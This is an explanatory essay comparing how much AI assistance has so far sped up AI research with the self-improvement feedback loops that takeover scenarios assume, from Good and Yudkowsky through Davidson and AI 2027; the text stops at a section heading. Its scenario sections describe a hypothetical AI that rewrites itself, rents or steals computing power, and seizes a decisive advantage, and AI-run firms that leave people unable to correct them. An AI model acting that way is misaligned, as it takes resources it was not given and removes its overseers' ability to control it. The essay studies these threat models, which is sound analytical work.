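# Early automation of AI research compared with the feedback loops assumed by takeover scenarios

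## How AI research is done and what it means for AI to speed it up

AI research and development (AI research, for short) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, or cheaper to build and run. It includes inventing training methods, gathering data, running experiments and building tools for models to use. Since about 2023, staff at the leading AI companies have used their own models to help with this work. That creates a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI.

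In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion", and many scenarios of AI takeover still rest on a fast version of that cycle. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. According to the report, some observers see the early stages of Good's loop in today's laboratories, while others see something more like the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets. Both groups could be describing the same work, but they disagree about how much of a gain at one point in the research process carries through to a better model.

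### The stages of the work

Economists who study automation usually start from a list of tasks. For the American economy they use O\*NET, a government database of about 1,000 occupations, but its entries for computer scientists are far too broad to show which parts of AI research a machine can do. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, offers a finer list of over sixty tasks in six categories. The website Envisioning lists the categories as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

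Suppose a team suspects that a model learns mathematics better when its practice problems go from easy to hard. The team first decides to pursue this idea over dozens of others that compete for the same computers. It then designs the experiment, choosing how large the test models should be, how many runs to make and what would count as a fair comparison. To build the experiment, it writes the code, puts the problems in order and fixes bugs. It then runs the training on a cluster of specialised chips and watches for trouble. Next, it analyses the results to judge whether a two-point gain is real or noise, and whether it would hold in a model a hundred times larger. Finally, the team communicates the result to colleagues, who use it when they decide what to try next.

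Some of these categories are broader than their names suggest. Epoch AI's "run" category includes monitoring training runs and fixing those that go wrong, as well as maintaining the hardware and keeping the company's public services online. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that running a small experiment can be as simple as starting the code, while a large training run requires rules of thumb and intervention during the run.

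A coarser division is also common. Toner and colleagues separate the tasks of research scientists (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, allocating computing power, interpreting odd results) from those of research engineers (writing code, fixing bugs, finding efficiency gains, building datasets). *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides the work in nearly the same way. The distinction matters because AI began helping with engineering tasks first. At the time of the 2025 workshop, it appeared to provide the most value in coding.

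That help has come in three phases, with blurred edges:

- In 2023 and 2024 it meant code completion and chat. A model suggested a snippet and a person pasted it into an editor.
- In 2025 it meant agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by writing code, running it and correcting it.
- In 2026 agents work for hours at a time and in parallel, and hand parts of the job to other agents.

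By February 2026, software developers relied on AI enough to spoil experiments. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, was running a study that compared developers' work with and without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers it surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI.

Epoch AI rates each of its sixty-odd tasks from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The raters acknowledge that the scores are subjective. They also worry that AI systems may one day make progress in ways that look nothing like the human workflow, which a list of human tasks would not capture. For instance, AI systems doing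 research might have no use for a memo summarising key takeaways.

### What goes in, and how to measure what comes out

These stages use four inputs: labour, experiment compute, training compute and data. Experiment compute is the computing power a company uses to test ideas, and training compute goes into the final run that produces a model. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add a fifth input, the compute that runs the AI assistants themselves. They found no public data on how much of it the companies use.

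Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the other 90 percent going into experiments. By another estimate, researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models. Labour, the input that AI assistance most directly multiplies, is therefore expensive but far from all that AI research requires.

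One measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, the performance a method gets from a given amount of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so efficiency doubles if a new method reaches the same level with half the compute. Their simplest example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain across all of model development, which includes more than this first stage of training, range from 3.5 to 10 times. The range is wide partly because companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024.

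Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains its new model with three times the compute of the last one, using methods three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown ninefold. The measure is appealing because it combines two kinds of progress in a single number, but the two are not cleanly separable. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite put efficiency gains at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest, so how much an algorithmic advance helps depends on how much compute a company has to use it with.

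In these terms, the feedback loop has two steps. First, researchers, AI assistants and experiment compute together improve algorithmic efficiency. Then that efficiency combines with training compute and data to produce a more capable model, which is used as a research assistant in turn. (In a slower loop, better models earn revenue that buys more chips.) AI assistance acts on the first step, so its effect on the next model also depends on the researchers, experiment compute, training compute and data.

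### Three meanings of "speed-up"

People who report that AI is speeding up research may mean that a task takes less time, that a researcher gets more done, or that models improve faster. The speedup is usually largest for individual tasks, smaller for a researcher's total output, and smallest for the rate at which models improve.

Speed-ups on individual tasks are the easiest to observe and give the most favourable picture of AI's effect. One machine learning researcher told the 2025 workshop that, on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes work that would otherwise take hours. The overall gain depends on which tasks are chosen and on the time spent around them. METR (2026) cautioned in January that benchmark results do not convert into research speed without counting the time a person spends writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code by hand.

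Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies what a researcher gets done in a given time. It is smaller than the speedup on the tasks AI helps with, because researchers also do other work. In May, METR (2026) gave the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. If AI doubles the speed of writing code changes, the same work takes six hours, a gain of 33 percent. If the engineer instead keeps spending four hours on documents and four on code, the day yields four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken twelve hours before, a gain of 50 percent. The gain in value should lie between the two, because the four extra code changes are worth having but were not worth the hour each used to take. When AI makes coding five times faster, the gap widens, with gains of 67 percent on the old tasks, 200 percent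 on the new ones, and 124 percent in value under METR's assumptions.

METR's researchers call work that someone does only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". Such tasks can make a survey misleading even when nobody exaggerates, because people asked how long today's work would have taken without AI will include these tasks in their answers. METR (2026), a survey published the same month, therefore had separate questions about speed and value.

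The third quantity is the research speed-up, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the overall pace of research progress, given the computing power actually available. It is smaller than researcher uplift because research also depends on other inputs, such as computing power. A training run that takes three days on a cluster still takes three days even if the code took only ten minutes to write.

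In a July note for METR, Kwa (2026) used a reported rise in coding output to estimate the effect of AI on research as a whole. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging about 8 times as much code per day as before AI agents. Kwa assumed that coding used to fill half of a researcher's time, that AI helped with nothing else, and that coding and other work combine according to the Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard economic model that weights each input by its share. Researcher uplift is then 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.8. To estimate the effect on research as a whole, he borrowed rough weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which gives 2.8 to the power 0.55, or about 1.8.

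The figure therefore falls from 8 to 2.8 and then to 1.8. All of these steps are uncertain. AI may write wordier code than people do, which would lower every number after the first. Kwa's central estimate for uplift is nearer 2.5, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with the modelling. Any help outside coding would have the opposite effect. The weighting between labour and compute is a guess, though a reasoned one. Still, the figure shrinks whatever the exact exponents are, and quoting the 8 as a measure of AI progress leaves out two steps.

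This order does not always hold. If AI became better than people at choosing experiments, researchers would learn more from each day on the cluster, and research could speed up by more than the hours saved would suggest. Models can also improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI assistance, above all because a company has bought more chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's researchers tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

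### Amdahl's law

Much of this shrinkage follows a rule that the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for machines with many processors: the part of a job that does not get faster limits the whole. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes 60 percent of the work in a research project ten times faster, the project takes 0.46 of its original time (0.4 for the unchanged work and 0.06 for the rest), so it is about 2.2 times faster overall. Raising the speed-up on that 60 percent to a hundredfold brings the total to just under 2.5, and it can't exceed 2.5 even if that work becomes instant. Extending the original tenfold speed-up to 80 percent of the work brings the total to about 3.6. Past a certain point, the overall speed-up depends more on how many stages of research AI can handle than on how fast it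 handles any one of them.

At Anthropic, for example, human review of code became a new bottleneck as AI increased the amount of code the company produced.

Amdahl's formula understates the gain, however, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, whereas real researchers shift towards the tasks that AI has made faster. For METR's engineer, with half the day's work running twice as fast, the formula gives 1/(0.5 + 0.25), which is the 33 percent gain on old tasks and the low end of the range. For a tenfold speed-up on 60 percent of the work, the Cobb–Douglas formula gives 10 to the power 0.6, or about 4, while Amdahl's gives 2.2. The results differ only because the formulas make different assumptions about how easily one kind of work can replace another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

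Kwa argues that the strictest case cannot hold for coding. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code output, however fast coding became. Anthropic saw output rise to 8 times its earlier level. This is evidence against a rigid bottleneck within the researcher's own work, provided the new lines of code are worth about as much as the old. It doesn't show whether researchers can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. The economist Benjamin Jones identifies similar unknowns for research in general. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2026), he argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

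### What "recursive self-improvement" refers to

The most common name for the feedback loop, "recursive self-improvement", also has the least settled meaning. Cunningham (2026) collected six decades of usage in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In the older texts, a single program improves itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase, wrote in 2007 of a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an early AI that designs an improved version of itself. In recent texts, what improves is more often a company, including its staff, chips and models.

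Authors also disagree about how strong the loop must be for the term to apply. In July, METR (2026) sorted the ways people use it. Some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Others require feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Jack Clark, who co-wrote that definition, has elsewhere distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of the AI companies.

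Whether the event has already happened depends on the definition. Under the loosest one, it had happened by 2025 at the latest, when companies were already using language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers. Under Anthropic's definition, it had not happened by June 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in November that a naive extrapolation put "full RSI" less than a year away. He meant something well beyond the feedback that everyone agrees exists.

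Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning whether progress would keep getting faster if the human workforce and the supply of compute stopped growing. This differs from asking whether AI can do all the research, because a fully automated laboratory could still slow down if each new idea were harder to find than the last or if experiments had to wait for chips, while a laboratory that still employed people could accelerate if each improvement in its AI models raised their output enough. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In Cunningham and colleagues' models, it follows only for some values of the returns to research, which have to be measured.

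## The feedback loops that takeover scenarios assume

People who write takeover scenarios have mostly had to guess at those returns, and their guesses differ widely. They also disagree about what the loop improves (one program's code, a company's training methods, or the whole economy), who does the improving, and whether a cycle takes an hour or a year. Some scenarios predict a lot about years like 2025, while others predict almost nothing, so it is hard to use the record since 2023 as evidence against the latter.

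A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A sudden takeoff lasts days to months, and a gradual one lasts years. The older labels "fast", "hard", "slow" and "soft" are less reliable because writers define them differently. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* records that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses "slow" for a takeoff that most people would call fast, in which the world economy doubles in four years and later in a single year.

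### A machine that redesigns itself

I. J. Good's 1965 argument rests on one premise, that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that outdoes people at every intellectual activity will therefore also outdo them at designing machines. Good did not say how long each new generation of machines would take. According to the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), designing the first one would require understanding more about the human brain, human thought, or both. The work leading up to that machine is therefore ordinary human science, and the loop starts only once a machine surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity.

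Good also didn't say how large each improvement would be. If the successive gains are 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, every machine is better than the one before, but the total gain never reaches 20. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky (2013) quotes Chalmers on this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, whose main question is the size of the returns.

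His mathematics comes from the nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, the factor *k* is the number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to, on average, by splitting atoms. In AI, *k* stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible once the system reinvests it. Yudkowsky describes three cases:

- If *k* is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". This could happen if each equal gain in ability took exponentially more computing work than the last.
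- If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", steady exponential growth like that of the world economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. No single AI contributes more than a sliver of total progress, so growth speeds up everywhere at once.
- If *k* is far above 1 and reinvestment is quick, the result is an "explosion".

The speed of reinvestment matters as much as *k*. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago, the first to sustain a chain reaction, had a *k* of 1.0006 in December 1942, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky argues that, for the same reason, an AI would prefer a gain of 0.1 percent an hour to a hundredfold gain once a year.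 Compounded over a year, the hourly gain comes to more than 6,000-fold.

In Yudkowsky's typical scenario, a company, university, hedge fund or government builds a system whose improvements to itself do not level off. The system rewrites its own algorithms and rents or steals more computing power. It may take years or seconds to become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at nearly everything. Yudkowsky supposes that the AI can make large gains by doing better computer science than its makers, and that it can do so on hardware already within reach, because waiting for new chip factories would be far too slow. He also supposes that it can keep reinvesting these gains until it is far ahead. Separately from the loop, he supposes that the AI can then turn thought into physical power, for instance by designing tiny machines out of proteins. He leans towards a single winner, because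 the loop could turn a lead of only seven days into a gap no rival could close.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for such high returns is human evolution. Natural selection, which has no foresight, kept improving the brains of human ancestors, and he sees no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the last. Selection applied fairly steady pressure from outside, whereas a self-improving AI's own ability would drive its improvement, so progress that was steady under evolution should speed up. A simpler illustration uses Moore's law, the long-run doubling of computing power about every 18 months. If the researchers ran on the chips, the second doubling would take nine months and the third four and a half, and the entire series of doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky does not rely on this illustration, because he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed.

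The evolutionary evidence is weak, as he partly concedes. It comes from one species, and problems that are hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, or vice versa.

His clearest prediction about the early phase is that a self-improving system either hits a "bottleneck" and stalls without outside help, as all AI systems did in 2013, or achieves a "breakthrough" into an explosion. He wrote that the zone of slow, steady self-improvement between the two "need not be wide". He was very unsure what signs of competence a system would show on the way.

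In the feedback loop at today's AI companies, most of the gains are delayed, because a better training method helps mainly after the company has trained another model with it.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the same question into one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom's term "the crossover" refers to the point at which the system begins to supply most of it.

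What happens after the crossover depends on the denominator. If optimisation power is proportional to the system's intelligence, *I*, from that point on, it equals *cI* for some constant *c*.

- **Constant recalcitrance.** If recalcitrance is always *k* (a new constant, unrelated to Yudkowsky's), the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c*/*k*)*I*. The solution is exponential growth. If the first doubling takes a year, every later doubling takes a year too.
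- **Falling recalcitrance.** If the system gets easier to improve as it gets smarter, so that recalcitrance is *k*/*I*, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c*/*k*)*I*². Each doubling now takes half as long as the one before: a year, six months, three months. The formula reaches infinity at the end of the second year. In reality some other limit, such as chips or energy, would take over before then.

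Rising recalcitrance slows growth. If recalcitrance equals *kI*, the two effects cancel, so intelligence grows by the same amount each year and successive doublings take one, two and then four years. The philosopher Toby Ord describes the general pattern by making the growth rate proportional to a power of the growing quantity. Growth is exponential when the feedback is exactly proportional to that quantity, faster with increasing returns and slower with decreasing returns.

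Under this equation, two different situations produce exponential growth. In one, a team of fixed size works on a problem that gets easier as the system improves, so optimisation power is constant and recalcitrance is *k*/*I*. In the other, the system does all its own improvement against constant recalcitrance. A forecaster who sees steady exponential growth during the run-up therefore can't tell from the curve which situation produced it. Only in the first situation does growth turn explosive when the system starts to help.

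Some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance have held up better than others. One was that a human-level machine able to read very quickly could absorb the contents of the internet and leap ahead. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* replied that such a machine would surely have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Language models followed the participant's order, since companies trained them on much of the public internet years before the models could do useful research. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern, looks at industries with falling costs and finds the evidence ambiguous, because costs often fall when more effort goes in and because industries also borrow progress made elsewhere. Returns usually diminish when people optimise a system for a long time.

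The argument therefore rests mostly on growth in optimisation power. A fair criticism in the same discussion is that Bostrom never quantified the crossover. The tentative figures that METR's researchers gave for Anthropic in October 2026 allow a crude estimate. If the pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, then AI supplied about 40 percent of the current pace. That would put the company a little short of the crossover, though contributions that depend on each other can't be separated so neatly.

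### A brain in a box

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, also uses Bostrom's equation, but attributes all the speed to low recalcitrance, the denominator. He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence and that someone will instead discover a different kind of AI that learns more like a human brain. He expects recalcitrance to be low for that AI all the way from its first impressive result to superintelligence.

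Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that such a method exists. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. Its design has to fit into a small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and computers without any change to that design. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack, and that their developers compensate with vast amounts of computing power and engineering.

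He expects the required inputs to be tiny. Getting from a method that looks relevant to one that is superintelligent might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He estimates that AI 2027, a scenario in which language models become superintelligent, implies millions of person-years for the same gap. Training might need about one consumer gaming graphics card and a couple of weeks. He expects the transition to take two years at most, and possibly no time at all if a single training run crosses both thresholds in the same week.

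In Byrnes's scenario, a small human team makes the improvements, and AI that improves AI is optional. Byrnes thinks self-improvement would only shorten the end of an already short period, because an AI good enough at research to improve itself would already be good at everything else. A weak research loop at today's companies would therefore barely affect his scenario.

Byrnes admits that potentially very profitable technologies seldom wait years for a sudden breakthrough that could have come earlier, though he lists exceptions such as wheeled suitcases. A subtler objection is that developers would use the advantages of software, such as speed and copying, to make up for other weaknesses long before AI reached human level, so no easy gains would be left when it did. He answers that some ingredient would then have to be the slow one, and he cannot see which. This reply is weak because no one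 should expect to be able to identify the slow ingredient in a method that hasn't been invented.

In this scenario, the new kind of AI is obscure, unimpressive and useful for little beyond toy demonstrations until two years, or much less, before superintelligence. Its makers may never release it, or even use it much themselves. Meanwhile, language models get better and cheaper, and people take them for granted. Byrnes made one testable prediction, that language models would remain a "mundane productivity enhancer" like code editors and software libraries. Agents that work for hours and an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic already fit that description poorly. The rest of his scenario is harder to test. He writes that he is not sure he would care if language models discovered the new method themselves, because the danger that concerns him begins afterwards.

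### Weaker AI comes first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) objects that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent system would already transform the world, producing almost as much growth and almost as great military capabilities. By the time the incredibly intelligent system arrived, the world would already contain AI systems nearly as capable.

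The loop is correspondingly broad. AI and the economy improve together, and many companies do the work, with AI taking a growing share of it. The inputs include everything an industry needs, such as researchers, chips, power stations and customers' money. Each cycle takes years. The early phase brings dramatic changes. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano writes that the disagreement is mostly about this phase, before anyone builds powerful AI, and whether weaker systems will have changed the world by then.

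He also proposed a test, by which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas an economy that grows at 3 percent a year takes more than two decades to double. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, checked whether each past doubling of world output had been preceded by one that took at most four times as long. Using rough estimates that reach back thousands of years, it found that this pattern usually held, with two apparent exceptions, one of which began around 4000 BC.

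*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that the test is flawed because AI can progress gradually and still fail it. Suppose AI makes up a thousandth of world output and quadruples every year while the rest of the economy doesn't grow. After four and a half years, world output has grown by only about half. It then doubles over the next year without first having doubled over four years, even though the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

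Research also affects world output only indirectly, so a company could make its research several times faster for a year or two without changing world output at all. Evidence from AI companies bears more directly on Christiano's premise that weaker versions come first. That premise has held up well so far, as simple code completion came before agents. There is much less evidence for the separate claim that each kind of AI transforms the economy before its successor arrives.

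### One winner in a gradual takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, argued in 2019 that a single project could take over even if its rivals were nearly its equals. He granted for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. During the Industrial Revolution, he reasoned, a country 30 years ahead of everybody else could have conquered the world. With AI, the lead required would shrink to between 0.3 and 3 years, which technology companies often have. The feedback loop in this argument runs inside each project. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones, and it can keep its discoveries secret.

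Kokotajlo (2021) withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to take over the world.) He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A project with 90 more ideas than its rival is three years ahead if the rival finds 30 ideas a year, but less than four months ahead if the rival finds 300. Faster progress shortens the lead a project needs, but it also shortens the lead the project has.

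A project that made all its own discoveries could keep its lead in time. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most ideas were public, it would be as if 90 percent of the acceleration came from a wind that blows on both cars, and the gap in seconds would shrink dramatically. He still considered a decisive lead plausible if one corporation did about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research.

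In a gradual takeoff, much depends on how much of the world's AI research is done and kept in one place. A company increases that concentration when it reserves its best AI research assistants for its own staff. Early signs would be growing secrecy and a widening gap between the AI that the leading company uses and the AI it sells. If close rivals reproduced each other's results within months, that would be evidence against such concentration.

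### Research automated by degrees

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, models a feedback loop centred on AI research. In the model, AI capability rises continuously with effective compute, which grows through more training compute and better algorithms. More capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, including AI research. That speeds up the improvement of algorithms and chips, so effective compute grows faster and the next AI system can do a still larger share.

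Davidson measures takeoff from AI that could do 20 percent of tasks to AI that could do all of them. With the framework's central values, this requires about 3,000 times more effective compute. Effective compute grows about 20-fold a year during this period, so takeoff lasts roughly three years. Less and more cautious assumptions give between half a year and 16 years. Takeoff is fast in the model because AI progress is already fast and the feedback loop adds to it, not because the model has a jump built in.

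*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a sequence in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research. Early systems such as Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, speed up progress a little. Later systems that help with research decisions speed it up more, and near-human systems could eventually do the vast majority of the work. The early stages therefore take slightly less time than they would have without AI, and the last stages take far less. Superhuman AI follows within a year of full automation.

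AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, presents a similar process as a month-by-month story about one fictional company. It measures progress with a research multiplier, its term for the research speed-up. The first of its four milestones is a "superhuman coder", which its *Timelines Forecast* defines as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Its *Takeoff Forecast* covers what happens after that milestone.

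| Milestone | Date in the story | Forecast, with range | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | starting point | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human researcher, faster and in many copies | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 |
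| Superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 |

To get these dates, the forecasters estimated how long each step would take people without AI help, then divided by the multiplier. They estimated that people would need 19 years to get from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher. That step would take about nine months at a constant 25 times the human pace, but the multiplier climbs towards 250 along the way, which shortens it to about four months. The next step would take people 95 years, or between four and five months at 250 times the human pace.

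The calendar dates are more precise than the inputs behind them. The 80 percent interval is 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year estimate, and 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year estimate. The multipliers are also judgements. The whole sudden ending depends on them, because it happens within a few months, when a company could add only a limited number of chips, so nearly all the acceleration has to come from AI labour.

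In AI 2027, AI assistance makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster in early 2026 and three times faster in January 2027, before AI has taken over coding completely. METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic, which covers all causes, lies between the two. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the forecasters' earlier model had, in significant part because evidence had made them less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before that point.

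### Scenarios that need no research loop

Several well-known takeover scenarios don't depend on these feedback loops. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a society that hands more and more decisions to AI systems trained to hit measurable targets. The targets drift away from what people want, and people gradually lose the ability to correct them. In a second part of the essay, systems that seek influence become so widespread that a crisis sets many of them off at once. In 2021, Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described a "production web" in which companies automate their management as well as their production, trade mostly with one another, and use up resources that people need. In his faster "flash economy" scenario, several very capable systems appear at about the same time and build an economy among themselves too quickly for people to follow.

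Economic competition drives these stories. A firm that keeps a person in charge of every decision loses business to one that does not, so firms hand over control whether or not they want to. Each cycle is a round of investment and adoption that improves the firms' output. AI has to be good enough to run a company, but the argument does not depend on how it got that good; human researchers with bigger computing clusters could get it there. The flash economy scenario requires capable systems to arrive close together, which could result from a research loop or from a breakthrough by people.

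Evidence about research automation therefore bears only on the timing of these scenarios. Suppose AI able to manage firms is ten years away at the old pace of research, and adoption would take another ten. If research permanently doubled in speed, the total would fall from 20 years to 15, because laws, factories and habits don't change faster just because research does. Legislators and customers would have less time to notice the problem. But a weak or stalled research loop would only postpone the danger.

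### What a threshold scenario predicts before its threshold

By late 2026, AI had been helping with AI research for more than three years, and no single system had pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Defenders of sudden takeoff answer that this is weak evidence against their view, because their claim is about what happens beyond a level of ability that no system has reached. The wiki page *Soft-hard takeoff* makes the distinction clear by separating the shape of progress before takeoff from the speed of takeoff. It suggests that Yudkowsky may be writing only about the speed, and that Christiano may not disagree with him about that.

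The reactor partly supports this reply. Fermi had calculated that it would sustain a reaction once the builders laid the 57th layer of uranium, so the lack of one at 56 layers was no evidence against him. But as *k* approached 1, the neutron count rose to a higher level each time the operators pulled the control rod further out. Below the threshold, each neutron from outside leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … neutrons, which equals 1/(1 − *k*). The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If returns on AI research rise smoothly towards the threshold, progress should likewise become a growing multiple of what people contribute. This early sign would be absent only if *k* jumped, for instance because someone found a new kind of algorithm. Yudkowsky allows for such a jump, and Byrnes expects one.

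The record can still shift the odds, though not by much. Suppose several years of modest, visible help from AI had a 90 percent probability under a gradual account and a 50 percent probability under a threshold account that made no firm prediction either way. Seeing those years would multiply the odds in favour of the gradual account by 1.8, taking someone who began at even odds to about 64 percent. The evidence counts for more against Yudkowsky's claim that the zone between stalling and exploding is narrow, since AI companies have spent years in what looks very like that zone. He could object that his claim concerned systems without outside help, while thousands of engineers are helping these.

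Christiano also challenged Yudkowsky to bet on forecasts about AI, science or technology in general. He reasoned that someone with a correct view of how technology advances should win bets on ordinary questions too.

A small team matching the leading models with a thousandth of their computing power would be much stronger evidence for Byrnes's scenario. A research speed-up that rose from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10 within a few months, with no matching growth in chips, would support the sudden scenarios generally. These scenarios would become less likely if AI took over one research task after another and progress sped up a little each time, or if rivals kept catching up with every advance within months.

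The faster progress of 2026 lends little support to Yudkowsky's 2013 model or to Byrnes's scenario, because neither predicted it. Davidson and AI 2027 did expect research to speed up while people were still doing much of the work, so the absence of a speedup would have counted against them.

| Loop | Who improves what | How long it takes | What the early phase should look like |
|---|---|---|---|
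| Good | A machine designs its successor | Unspecified | Human science, with no loop until a machine surpasses everyone |
| Yudkowsky | One system rewrites its own algorithms on hardware within reach | Seconds to years | Systems stall without outside help; slow self-improvement is rare or brief |
| Bostrom | People, then the system itself, raise its intelligence | Minutes to days if fast, months or years if moderate | Growth driven by people until the crossover |
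| Byrnes | A small team develops a new learning algorithm | 0 to 2 years | The new method looks irrelevant, while language models improve separately |
| Christiano | Many companies improve AI and the economy together | Years | Weaker AI transforms the world first; output doubles in four years before it doubles in one |
| Kokotajlo | Each project builds on public ideas and its own secret ones | Years | Leads shrink in calendar time unless one project does much of the research |
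| Davidson | AI takes over a growing share of research on algorithms and chips | About 3 years from 20 to 100 percent of tasks | Small research speed-ups that grow with the share of tasks |
| AI 2027 | One company's AI systems improve its algorithms | Under a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence | A multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027 |
| *What failure looks like*, production web, flash economy | Competing firms hand decisions to AI | Years, or much less in the flash economy | Wide adoption and less human oversight, with or without faster research |

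## Writing code: what AI assistance did to output

Programming is the part of AI research where the effect of AI assistance is easiest to measure. Since 2022, economists and technology companies have run trials that randomly decide who may use AI. The participants were software developers in general, so the results apply to AI research only as far as the work is similar. The AI companies' own records cover people who do AI research but have no comparison group.

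### Trials of code completion

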